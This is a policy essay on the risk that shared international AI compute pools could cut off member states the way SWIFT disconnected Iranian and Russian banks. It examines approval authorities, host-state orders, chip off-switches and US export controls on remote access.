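# Denial of shared AI compute as a sanctions weapon

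## Shared AI compute and the power held at network hubs

A shared compute pool is a stock of AI chips that several states own, supervise or draw on under common rules. It needs an approval authority, a body that decides which states may use the chips and for which jobs. No global pool of this kind exists, but several proposals for governing advanced AI rely on some version of one. Frontier AI systems need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide, so a body that monitors and controls the chips can exert a degree of control over AI development that it could hardly achieve through software.

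Suppose a mid-sized country joins an international pool of shared AI compute. Over several years it moves its AI work, including training new models and running the ones its hospitals use every day, to a shared facility on another state's territory, and it lets its own data centres run down. Then it quarrels over a border with a powerful member, which wants it out of the pool even though it has broken none of the pool's rules. Either the approval authority or the host state, on whose territory and under whose law the facility operates, could suspend it.

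Sanctions forced SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022. A government that expects a shared compute pool to cut off members in the same way has good reason not to join. If enough governments with AI programmes stay out, the pool will control too few chips to do its work.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Its most useful property for regulators is that whoever controls the chips can restrict access to them, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls excludability. Chips are physical objects that an operator can keep locked in a building, whereas anyone can copy a model once it has leaked. Excludability also makes it possible to deny compute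 as a sanction. Compute may not always be excludable, since the kinds of hardware that can support AI development could change.

AI compute is unevenly distributed among states. It is usually measured in H100 equivalents, with one unit equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from the research group Epoch AI for October 2025: about 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 members combined. The United States had nearly fourteen times as much as those six countries.

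Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, and each answer to a user takes a little more compute. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the two have different economics. The cost of inference rises with the number of users and is incurred wherever the users are. Training costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion will use the result, and it requires a large concentration of chips while it runs. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run, which cost roughly $0.5 billion in 2025, will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and that the cluster needed for it will cost over $20 billion. They caution about the method behind these numbers, and the trend may well change. But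 the argument for pooling compute depends only on training having a large fixed cost that several states can split.

The economic case for sharing compute applies mostly to training. A member's risk also depends on whether it has moved training or inference into the pool. A state that loses access to training can keep using any finished model it has a copy of, provided it has chips to run it on, and it falls behind gradually. If it has also moved its inference into the pool, a cut-off stops its services the same day.

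### Who would hold the chips

The most detailed plan for international supervision would keep AI chips in the countries where they already are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other states would join. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared site that inspectors can enter. This threshold is low, since sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026) compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory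 owns.

Compute can be monitored without changing who owns it. Large data centres would stay where they are, and privately owned ones would remain so. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their machines to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

The draft treaty also limits what members may do with the chips. It measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that chips perform. It does not restrict runs below 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s would complete in about a week, and it bans runs above 10^24, which would take the same chips two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading models in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered it. For anything in between, an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve in writing before training starts, and either can refuse. Running existing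 models, known as inference, remains lawful under supervision. Since hardly anyone could train a large model under this treaty, members would most fear losing access to inference.

A member of this regime that fell out with Washington would still have its machines inside its own borders, guarded by its own police. That physical control is valuable, but it might protect the state less in future if a foreign body could turn the chips off remotely. The draft treaty provides for hardware that would let its governing council do this if it cannot verify what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues expect on-chip controls robust enough to resist a capable state to need two to five more years of development.

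The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would take most or all of the chips out of national control. It would gather frontier compute for both training and inference into a few secure sites, starting with the largest existing training centres and merging them over time. The organisation would develop the most advanced models itself. Governments would run those models for approved purposes on compute that the organisation tracks, under quotas meant to reflect population and need better than the present distribution does. Penalties for breaking the rules would include withdrawing access in steps. States would regain control of more of the compute as trust grows, but the plan sets no date for this.

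The MIRI draft treaty lets a member keep its chips but requires permission for some uses of them, whereas the IOCCR requires a member to give up its chips and get permission to compute at any serious scale. The IOCCR plan also puts off-switches on the chips, because a defecting state that had kept chips on its own soil could otherwise go on using them despite a ban on access to shared compute.

An older idea shows how such a body might acquire its position without any state surrendering a data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "compute reserve", run by an authority that would buy up new chips and resell them or lease capacity on them, at a rate chosen to control the pace of AI progress. The authority could refuse to sell or lease large numbers of chips to actors it had not vetted. To induce states to take part, the reserve could be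 made the main or only source of advanced chips. A state that worries about being shut out will see this exclusivity as the chief danger, because it removes the state's outside option, meaning what it could do for itself without the pool.

The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues starts from a fear of dependence. It is written for "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing infrastructure but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can buy American or Chinese AI and risk the seller degrading or ending the service, or it can hold back and grow weaker. The blueprint proposes that bridge powers pool their capacity and train frontier models together. It advises them to minimize their use of compute that is outside the partnership or foreign-owned, partly because a foreign provider could cut off access if rivalry between states sharpens.

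The partnership would have a few core facilities, deliberately fewer than it has members, because concentrating people and machines in one place still brings some advantage. The hosts would hold the joint compute, and the other members would have a treaty right to it, plus whatever compute they kept at home. They might keep quite a lot, since the blueprint is about training and lets members decide where to run the finished models. It also mentions a looser arrangement, already the subject of a Franco-British collaboration, in which national computing centres contribute to a joint training job but keep control of their own data and machines. Members of such a pool would have much less to lose from a dispute.

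Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a partnership makes political denial harder. They reason that a single state faces few internal obstacles to withholding a technology from others, whereas members with different strategic interests would find it hard to agree on blanket withholding and keep it up. This is plausible for a partnership of rough equals, but less reassuring for a small member whose larger partners agree with one another, and the blueprint gives no example of the mechanism working. The partnership would also still depend on foreign goodwill. Its compute would in practice consist of chips from American companies, as the notes to the blueprint acknowledge, so a supplier outside the pool could still cut off its access to new hardware.

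All three are proposals. The closest operating example is EuroHPC, Europe's regional programme for shared supercomputers, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) lists in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* among initiatives that pool publicly funded compute for broad access. Its machines include Jupiter in Germany, which has about 24,000 AI-capable processors. EuroHPC shows that states can jointly pay for computers and share time on them. But it is a poor test of political denial, because its purpose is to widen access and governments don't need its permission to do AI work elsewhere.

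### Why networks grow hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, is the standard account of how a shared service becomes a weapon. Its title is now the name for using control over a network's central points to coerce others who depend on the network. Farrell and Newman begin with the structure of networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In most large networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest, and much of the traffic must pass through them.

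Network hubs can form without anyone planning them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections, which makes those nodes more attractive to the next newcomers. Many services also become more useful to each customer as others sign up, and routing everything through one centre costs less than maintaining thousands of separate links. The organisation at the centre sees more of the network's activity and learns from it, which attracts still more partners. Once a hub has formed, even a better rival can displace it only by persuading a large number of users to move at about the same time, and each of them would rather wait for the others.

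SWIFT's origins illustrate the process and uncomfortably resemble the blueprint for bridge powers. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built a messaging system and hoped that other banks would adopt it. European banks and its American competitors did not want to depend on a rival, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. To avoid depending on one firm, the banks had created a hub that practically all of them came to depend on. Farrell and Newman stress that the founders never intended this result.

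Whoever controls a hub has two kinds of power. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others use of the hub. The more efficient the hub is than the alternatives, the more harm denial does. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can see everyone else, is the power to learn about others by watching what passes through the hub.

Monitoring would be part of a compute pool's official purpose. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who plans a training run above the lower threshold must show the treaty's technical body all the code and data, and that body passes information about declared runs to the United States and China. The IOCCR would monitor every interaction between its AI systems and the outside world. Safety may well require this monitoring, but the governments closest to the pool would also learn from it what each member is working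 on and which of its services could least withstand an interruption, which a government would want to know before threatening a cut-off.

The theory conflicts with the older liberal view of interdependence shaped by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that dependence usually runs in both directions, that global networks have several hubs, and that lopsided networks even out over time. If they are right, a state that cuts off a partner also harms itself and will mostly refrain. Farrell and Newman reply that key networks have grown more centralised. Their evidence comes from two detailed histories, one of financial messaging and one of the internet, which they describe as a plausibility probe. The histories show that states can and do exploit hubs, but not how often, so they provide no estimate of how likely this would be for compute.

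Compute may also not be a network in the relevant sense. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, but an hour on an H100 is worth no more to a hospital when a university in another country uses the same pool. In an open market with many suppliers, rented compute would be more like oil, Farrell and Newman's example of a good that is hard to weaponize in this way, because buyers can turn to other sellers and no single point controls the flow. Two things make compute easier to weaponize. First, its supply chain already has hubs. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Second, a treaty can close off the alternatives by law. The MIRI draft would do this by forbidding unmonitored clusters and setting a presumption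 against selling AI chips to states outside the agreement. A global compute pool with rules like these would be nearly unavoidable by design from its first day, whereas SWIFT took decades to become so.

This gives a state reasons both for and against joining. Banks came to depend on SWIFT before most of them had thought about sanctions. Governments negotiating a compute treaty know this history and can demand protections before they hand anything over.

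### Two conditions for using a hub

A state can use a central hub as a weapon only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to exploit it. Where the hubs lie in two or more jurisdictions, the governments concerned have to act together. The institutions required are laws that let officials give orders to the hub's operator and agencies competent to give them.

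The United States had jurisdiction over major internet hubs but lacked the institutions to deny other countries access to them. About 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents runs through some 300 cables, and by one estimate 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. The US government used this position for surveillance, compelling technology companies under the PRISM programme to hand over records on foreigners. But it did not use the position to shut other countries out. It had few legal means of making internet companies do so, because since the 1990s it had committed to keeping online commerce largely free of government control. Several administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests, and the government wrote exceptions into its sanctions on Iran so that technology companies could support open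 communication there.

SWIFT was headquartered in the European Union, but the EU's powers over finance were scattered. According to Farrell and Newman, the EU controlled SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on sanctions, at the urging of the United States.

The three compute designs distribute jurisdiction differently. An IOCCR with a handful of sites would put each host state in the position of Belgium or Virginia, whatever its charter promised, because the buildings, power supply and staff would be subject to local law. The Oxford partnership would do the same for the hosts of its core facilities. The MIRI draft spreads the chips, and jurisdiction over them, across the members' territories, but concentrates the power to give permission in a governing council that acts only by consensus. Disabling a member's chips would therefore require both Washington and Beijing to agree, and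 a close partner of either could probably count on that government to refuse. Either government could also block a new training run of any size on its own.

On the second condition, compute resembles finance more than the early internet. The United States can restrict AI hardware through export controls, which require government permission before a technology goes to certain foreigners, whereas it had no ready-made law for expelling a country from the web. Scher and colleagues note that it applied these controls to AI chips and chipmaking equipment for dozens of countries in the few years before 2025.

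## How SWIFT was used against Iran and Russia

A government wary of a compute pool would first examine SWIFT as a precedent. Since 2012, SWIFT has disconnected Iranian, Russian and Belarusian banks, nearly always because European Union law required it to. The exception was in November 2018, when it suspended Iranian banks under threat from the United States, although the EU opposed the US policy behind the threat.

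### What SWIFT carries and who governs it

SWIFT dates from 1973 and replaced the telex. According to SWIFT's *Swift and sanctions*, it is a cooperative under Belgian law, and its roughly 2,400 shareholders elect 25 directors, who represent banks across the world. The central banks of eleven rich countries and the European Central Bank oversee its security and resilience, with the National Bank of Belgium in the lead. Since 2012 a wider forum has also included the central banks of China, India, Russia and several other large economies. Russia's central bank received information there about the oversight of SWIFT but had no say over sanctions.

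SWIFT carries messages and holds no money. Suppose a company in Tehran owes a million euros to a supplier in Milan. The company's bank keeps a euro account at a bank in Frankfurt and sends that bank a SWIFT message asking it to debit the account and pay the supplier's bank. The money moves on the banks' own books and through the euro area's settlement system. If the Tehran bank loses SWIFT, the account in Frankfurt still exists, and the bank can still send instructions by fax, by telephone or over another messaging network. But staff at both ends must check by hand that each instruction is genuine and type it into their systems. This is slow and makes mistakes and fraud more likely, and many foreign banks will decide the business isn't worth the trouble.

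So disconnection makes it harder, but not impossible, for a bank to pay. To stop payments outright, governments use other measures, such as an asset freeze, which would lock the Frankfurt account, or a ban on all business with the bank. They have usually combined these with disconnection, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the loss of SWIFT alone. The comparison with SWIFT probably understates the risk to a member of a compute pool, because the pool would supply the compute itself, and a state with no chips of its own would have no fallback like the fax machine.

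SWIFT describes itself as a neutral utility with no authority over sanctions, which it leaves to governments and legislators. It says that it can't choose among the sanctions regimes of different jurisdictions, and that as a Belgian company it must follow EU regulations. Neutrality in this sense means that SWIFT makes no political choices of its own, but it doesn't protect a bank that the EU has decided to exclude.

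SWIFT disconnected particular Iranian banks that the EU had listed, although people often say that it expelled Iran or Russia as a whole. In a March 2012 press release, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington group that campaigned for sanctions on Iran, called Iran "the first country in history to be thrown out of SWIFT". In a November 2018 policy brief, FDD counted the central bank and 15 others as disconnected, and noted that 11 more banks under American sanctions had stayed connected. (The New York Times reported "as many as 30" banks in a headline at the time.) Unlisted banks could still send messages, so Iran stayed partly connected. A compute authority could likewise suspend particular laboratories or ministries, but a state that drew on the pool through a single national account would lose all its access at once.

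### Iran, from surveillance to disconnection

American officials used SWIFT to gather intelligence for a decade before anyone used it to shut banks out. DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* (2018) recounts that the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to investigate terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. SWIFT held data on a server in the United States, where it was subject to American law. The programme was secret, and European lawmakers were outraged when they learned of it in 2006, according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Caught Up In The Squeeze Over The Iran Deal*.

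*Constructing a global panopticon* (Heath, 2025) reviews SWIFT's history and argues that laws made in many different places created the conditions for using the network in this way. One of the four legal processes it describes is "legibility", a word that fits some changes SWIFT made to its messages. In 2006 and 2007, SWIFT altered its payment format so that banks could give more detail about who was ordering a payment, as international rules against terrorist financing required. In 2010, it added space for information about the customers behind certain transfers between banks. These changes had a respectable purpose, but they also gave more information to any government able to read the messages.

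The push to cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT came in the winter of 2011–12, during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. A US law of 31 December 2011 targeted Iran's central bank and oil revenue. American lawmakers were soon working on more sanctions, the International Business Times reported, and advocacy groups wanted them to cover SWIFT. Bills in Congress threatened sanctions on SWIFT and on its directors personally. The threat to the directors was shrewd because they are bankers, and an international bank can hardly do business without access to the dollar.

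The Obama administration tried to stop the senators. According to an October 2018 FDD memo, the Treasury warned in January 2012 that SWIFT might respond to sanctions by cooperating less in monitoring illicit finance. The senators dismissed the argument and kept threatening sanctions.

SWIFT first said that it was looking for the right multilateral legal framework. By 17 February 2012 it was telling Reuters that it "stands ready to act" once it had clarity on the EU law then being drafted. FDD welcomed the statement the same day. Treasury & Risk's *Update from SWIFT Confab* (2012) reported that SWIFT's chief executive, Lázaro Campos, told a company conference in New York in early March that "no one wants to be in the middle of a political discussion." He also promised to disconnect the banks as soon as the wording of the EU law was clear, without waiting for the approvals.

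On 15 March, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) banned the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to people and entities already on the EU's Iran list. The ban takes up one paragraph of the decision, which doesn't mention SWIFT, though hardly any other company fitted the description. The Belgian Treasury confirmed that the ban applied, and SWIFT disconnected the listed banks on Saturday 17 March at 16:00 GMT. Regulation 267/2012, the detailed regulation that SWIFT cites in its later accounts, dates from 23 March, six days after the disconnection. In SWIFT's announcement of 15 March 2012, Campos called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" and said that the EU decision had forced the company to act.

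FDD later wrote that Congress had been the main driver and that the EU's action was only technically the cause. FDD had lobbied for the measure and had reason to credit Congress, but PYMNTS also describes the EU order as following an American initiative. SWIFT's readiness to comply with a law that did not yet exist also suggests that it felt the pressure. European governments had their own reasons to act. In January they had tightened their Iran sanctions over what they called serious and deepening concerns about the nuclear programme. The best evidence that the legal power lay with the EU is that SWIFT left 11 banks connected even though Washington had designated them. The disconnection came about two months after the first warnings.

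### Reconnection in 2016 and suspension in 2018

In July 2015 Iran and six world powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. SWIFT's *Iran sanctions agreement* (2015), issued the same day, told customers that the ban stayed in force until governments lifted it. In January 2016 the EU took many of the banks off its list and SWIFT reconnected them. They had been off the network for almost four years, including about six months waiting for governments to carry out the deal.

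In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed American sanctions. Many were secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties for dealing with a sanctioned state or firm, and they could reach foreign companies with no presence in the United States. As Farrell and Newman recount, America's European allies protested, and the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The EU still supported the deal and sought to bar SWIFT from complying with the sanctions under its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions.

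On 2 November 2018, three days before the sanctions on Iranian banks took effect, US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said publicly that the Treasury had told SWIFT to disconnect any Iranian bank the United States designated, as soon as technologically feasible, or face sanctions itself. He said SWIFT was "no different than any other entity", according to Iran Watch's transcript, *Briefing on Iran Sanctions*. He did not demand that SWIFT disconnect the whole country. Humanitarian payments to non-designated institutions could continue over SWIFT, though he warned banks to watch for disguised transactions.

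On 5 November, the day the sanctions took effect, SWIFT announced that it was suspending "certain Iranian banks", which it did not name. It called the step regrettable but necessary for the stability and integrity of the global financial system. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access* noted that SWIFT did not mention American sanctions. Mnuchin soon added on Twitter that he understood the central bank would also lose service, according to JNS's *SWIFT to disconnect from Central Bank of Iran*. Iranian.com reported that the EU called SWIFT's decision regrettable.

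SWIFT has never said that it gave in to American pressure. It describes the 2018 disconnections as an isolated event, based on "an assessment of the economic situation", and omits them from its list of the times it has disconnected banks because of sanctions. The timing strongly suggests that the American threat was the reason. SWIFT also had a motive for keeping quiet, because saying that it had obeyed the American order would have meant admitting that it had broken the blocking statute. Its explanation may still be true, though incomplete. If the United States had sanctioned SWIFT, American banks might have had to stop using it, which would have threatened the stability of payments everywhere.

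Whatever its motive, SWIFT used a power that is hard to reconcile with its claim to be neutral. It now says that it may restrict a customer's access in exceptional circumstances, where the stability of the wider financial system is at risk. SWIFT makes that decision on its own judgment, with no law requiring it. A compute pool's charter could give its operator a similar power by letting it suspend a member for the sake of safety or stability, and governments would be right to ask who could pressure the operator to use it.

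The disagreement between Europe and the United States ended in 2025. France, Germany and Britain triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran, and on 29 September the EU confirmed that it had reinstated its own, as Reuters' *EU confirms it has reinstated sanctions against Iran* (2025) reported. The EU relisted more than 200 people and entities, including Iran's central bank and several large commercial banks, and again barred European companies from supplying them with financial messaging services, according to Steptoe's *The EU Reimposes Nuclear-Related Sanctions on Iran*. European law has since required SWIFT to cut off the listed Iranian banks, whereas SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2018 without that legal backing.

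### Russia, from refusal in 2014 to routine exclusion

Calls to disconnect Russia from SWIFT began in 2014, after it annexed Crimea and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It "Has No Authority" To Unplug Russia Or Israel* recounts that in August the British government reportedly proposed blocking Russian banks from SWIFT ahead of an EU summit, but the EU did not take up the idea. In September the European Parliament, which cannot impose such a measure, passed a resolution asking the EU to consider it. Pro-Palestinian groups were also lobbying SWIFT at the time to disconnect Israeli banks.

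SWIFT answered all of them publicly in a statement on 6 October 2014. It said that it would "not make unilateral decisions to disconnect institutions" under political pressure, that the pressure itself risked undermining the systemic character of its services, and that it complied fully with European law. SWIFT was free to refuse, because no government with authority over it had ordered it to act. Four years later, when the request came with a credible threat, SWIFT did disconnect institutions unilaterally.

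Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States and Britain had been pushing for a SWIFT ban, Rappler (2022) reported. Two days after the invasion, the leaders of the European Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Canada and the United States announced that they would remove certain Russian banks from SWIFT, but did not yet name them. SWIFT replied that it would disconnect the banks once it received a legal instruction, according to Banking Exchange's *SWIFT Engages with Global Leaders to Restrict Russian Banks*.

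The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) of 1 March banned financial messaging from 12 March for seven banks: Bank Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank, VEB and VTB, Russia's second-largest lender. The ban also covered any entity in Russia more than half owned by one of the seven. The regulation forbade people to act knowingly as a substitute for a listed bank, and the European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) later warned providers against setting up arrangements that looked legal but let a listed bank get around the ban. On 4 March SWIFT circulated the banks' identifying codes so that its other customers could prepare.

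DLA Piper's *Explaining SWIFT and recent actions* notes that the EU's first round of SWIFT bans left out Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and Gazprombank, which is heavily involved in the energy sector. European countries were still buying Russian oil and gas and needed a way to pay for them. A bank's safety in that round therefore depended partly on how much the sanctioning governments needed it, a factor unrelated to SWIFT's rules. A compute pool member that supplied the others with electricity or scarce materials might have similar protection for as long as they had no other supplier.

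SWIFT disconnected the seven banks on 12 March, 16 days after the invasion and 11 days after the Council adopted the regulation. It disconnected three banks in Belarus, Russia's ally, on 20 March, under a separate regulation of 9 March. SWIFT told customers in March 2022 that it was a "global and politically neutral cooperative" and that diplomatic decisions by the EU, made in consultation with Britain, Canada and the United States, required it to act. The EU soon reconsidered some of its exceptions and, in a regulation of 3 June, added more banks, including Sberbank. SWIFT disconnected these on 14 June, again after 11 days.

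The list has grown since. In July 2025 the EU widened the messaging ban into a transaction ban, which forbids all European companies, including SWIFT, from doing business with the listed banks. The 20th package of sanctions against Russia, in April 2026, added 20 banks for a total of 70, according to EUbusiness' *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*. The 21st package added 33 more in July 2026. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* puts the total at more than 100 Russian banks, all of which are also barred from financial messaging.

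On 23 November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a proposed 22nd package that would extend the transaction ban to about 60 more Russian banks and remove all of them from SWIFT (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*, 2026). The proposal is not binding until the member states adopt it. The EU started with seven banks, and its diplomatic service has since used the heading *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks* (2026). It is still wrong to say that SWIFT expelled Russia, but the error makes much less practical difference than it did in 2022.

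The EU has also begun to penalise banks in other countries. The 20th package imposed the transaction ban on four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan that helped Russia evade sanctions or had joined Russia's own messaging network. The 21st added a bank in Mongolia, another in Kyrgyzstan and two Indian branches of Russian banks. These measures come close to the secondary sanctions that European governments resented in 2018.

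In July 2026 the EU lifted its ban on one Azerbaijani bank because, the Commission said, the reasons for listing it no longer applied. Listing and removal both require a unanimous decision of the Council, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia*. Unanimity makes it difficult to list a bank in the first place, which is presumably one reason why the EU did not cut Russian banks off from SWIFT in 2014. Once a bank is listed, the same rule lets a single government block its removal. A compute pool that required unanimity for suspensions would protect its members better if each suspension lapsed automatically unless everyone voted to renew it.

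### What the cases share, and how 2018 differs

| Episode | Who pressed for it | Law that required SWIFT to act | Time from pressure to cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012 | US senators and advocacy groups | EU decision of 15 March | About two months, the last two days after the EU decision |
| Russia, 2014 | British government, European Parliament | None | No cut-off |
| Iran, 2018 | US Treasury | None in the EU, which opposed the US policy | Six months after the US left the nuclear deal, three days after the public threat |
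| Russia, 2022 | United States and Britain, then the EU | EU regulation of 1 March | Two weeks after the leaders' joint statement |

The decisions to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022 came from outside SWIFT. Its owners had no vote on them, so shared ownership did not protect the listed banks. SWIFT could insist on a clear instruction, and it could delay, as it did in early 2012 while it waited for a European law. Once instructed, it had to comply by a set date.

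The United States pressed for disconnection in all three cases where it happened. In two of them, it needed the EU to make disconnection a legal requirement, and in 2014, when the EU issued no such order, Russian banks stayed connected. The need for both to agree protects a state mainly when it is on good terms with at least one of them.

The record also offers some reassurance to a government considering joining a pool. SWIFT operated for almost forty years before it disconnected any bank over sanctions. The targets were banks in Iran, whose nuclear programme had alarmed most of the major powers, and banks in Russia and its ally Belarus after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's earlier annexation of Crimea did not lead to disconnection. None of these cases resembles expelling a middling country over a trade dispute. But the threshold seems to have fallen with use. Disconnection,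 which Campos called unprecedented in 2012, has become a standard item in EU sanctions packages, with dozens of banks added at a time, and governments would already be used to imposing it by the time a body created after 2026 began operating.

In 2018 the government with legal authority over SWIFT opposed the American policy, but the Iranian banks lost access anyway. The case fits poorly with the first of Farrell and Newman's conditions, jurisdiction over the hub. The American government had no jurisdiction over SWIFT as a Belgian company, but it could punish the company, its directors and the banks that owned it, and the EU had no comparable way to protect them. This may be the most worrying of the four episodes for a compute pool, because it weakens the case for the most obvious remedy, putting the facility in a country that all the members trust. A pool based in Switzerland or Singapore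 would still need American chips, and its directors would still need bank accounts.

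## The points at which a state could be cut off from shared compute

A compute pool would give governments more ways to cut off a member than SWIFT did, because a pool needs buildings, electricity and a continuing supply of chips as well as an operator. The approval authority could refuse a member's jobs. The host state could order the operator to stop serving the member. The government of the country that supplies the chips could restrict who uses them, and whoever controls any remote off-switch could disable the chips. The approval authority could prevent only some of these actions.

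### Refusal and delay by the approval authority

An approval authority can deny compute without suspending anyone, by rejecting a job or leaving the application unanswered. The MIRI draft gives this power to the American and Chinese inspectors who must both approve training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations. Post-training, in which a developer adapts an existing model to a particular task or language, also needs approval above 10^22 operations, and the draft bans it above 10^23.

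Refusing a run takes effect immediately because the run has not started. Delaying it can do as much damage and leaves less evidence. MIRI's summary gives a state five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach but mentions no deadline for the inspectors, so an inspector could hold up a run for months by asking for more documents.

A state can still be cut off after its run begins. The treaty's technical body monitors the run, may ask for data on the model at set points, and can pause the work if it finds something alarming. In an emergency, its director-general can change key thresholds for up to 30 days without the governing council's agreement. The body can also insist that a facility shut down if nobody can verify what its chips are doing. All these powers have a good safety reason, but an official acting in bad faith could use any of them against a state.

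The two leading governments sit on the council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. A veto can protect a friendly state's training run that is already under way, but not one that has yet to start. If the technical body paused a run in a country close to China, for example, Beijing could veto the pause. But if the American inspector withheld approval before the run began, Beijing would have no decision to veto. An appeal would go to the council, where Washington could also block it.

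With SWIFT in 2012 and 2022, good relations with either the United States or the EU gave a country some protection. Under double approval, a state needs good relations with both Washington and Beijing to run a large job. The rule makes sense for safety, since neither government would trust the other to judge its own friends' training runs. But it also lets a single inspector block a harmless run on his own judgment.

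These controls apply to training. Scher and colleagues say that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive means. An authority that began by approving occasional training runs could therefore end up deciding whether a member's daily services continue.

A member that felt unfairly treated could leave, but only after 12 months' notice. During that year the council and the technical body could act to ensure it kept no capacity to build superintelligence, and it would probably lose much of the hardware it needed to manage alone as a result.

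### Orders from the host state

The state that hosts the data centre acts under its own law and can enforce an order the same day, because its police can enter the building and its grid powers it. It could require the operator to stop serving a member's institutions by putting them on a sanctions list, much as EU regulations required SWIFT to drop listed banks.

It could also close the whole facility. British lawmakers led by the MP Alex Sobel proposed letting the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal "kill switch" for rogue AI systems*. Their amendment concerns rogue AI, not sanctions, but a foreign government whose models ran in Britain would want to know who decides what threatens national security.

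European officials have the same worry about American services. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models. That month, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said she wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argues that Washington can't promise its allies that it will never cut off their access to American AI, although it could set clear rules for doing so and eventually write them into law. Any host of a compute pool would have the same difficulty, since a government can hardly bind its successors in an emergency.

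The approval authority could do little at the time. If the pool had spare capacity at a second site in another country, it could move the member's work there. A treaty might make the host's order unlawful, but the site's guards would still obey the host. The best protection may be the host's own interest, because the other members would notice and could put the next generation of chips elsewhere. A member that keeps its chips at home, as the MIRI draft allows, doesn't face this risk.

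### Conditions set by the supplier's government

The country that supplies the chips can restrict a compute pool in another country without sending anyone there. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

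For years these controls covered the chips but not their use over the internet. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

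Tan wrote in May 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could restrict such rentals by attaching conditions to chip exports but had never done so. Six months later, BIS issued a rule to restrict them, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. It is an interim final rule, so it became binding before the government collected comments.

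According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The Treasury also threatened SWIFT in 2018.

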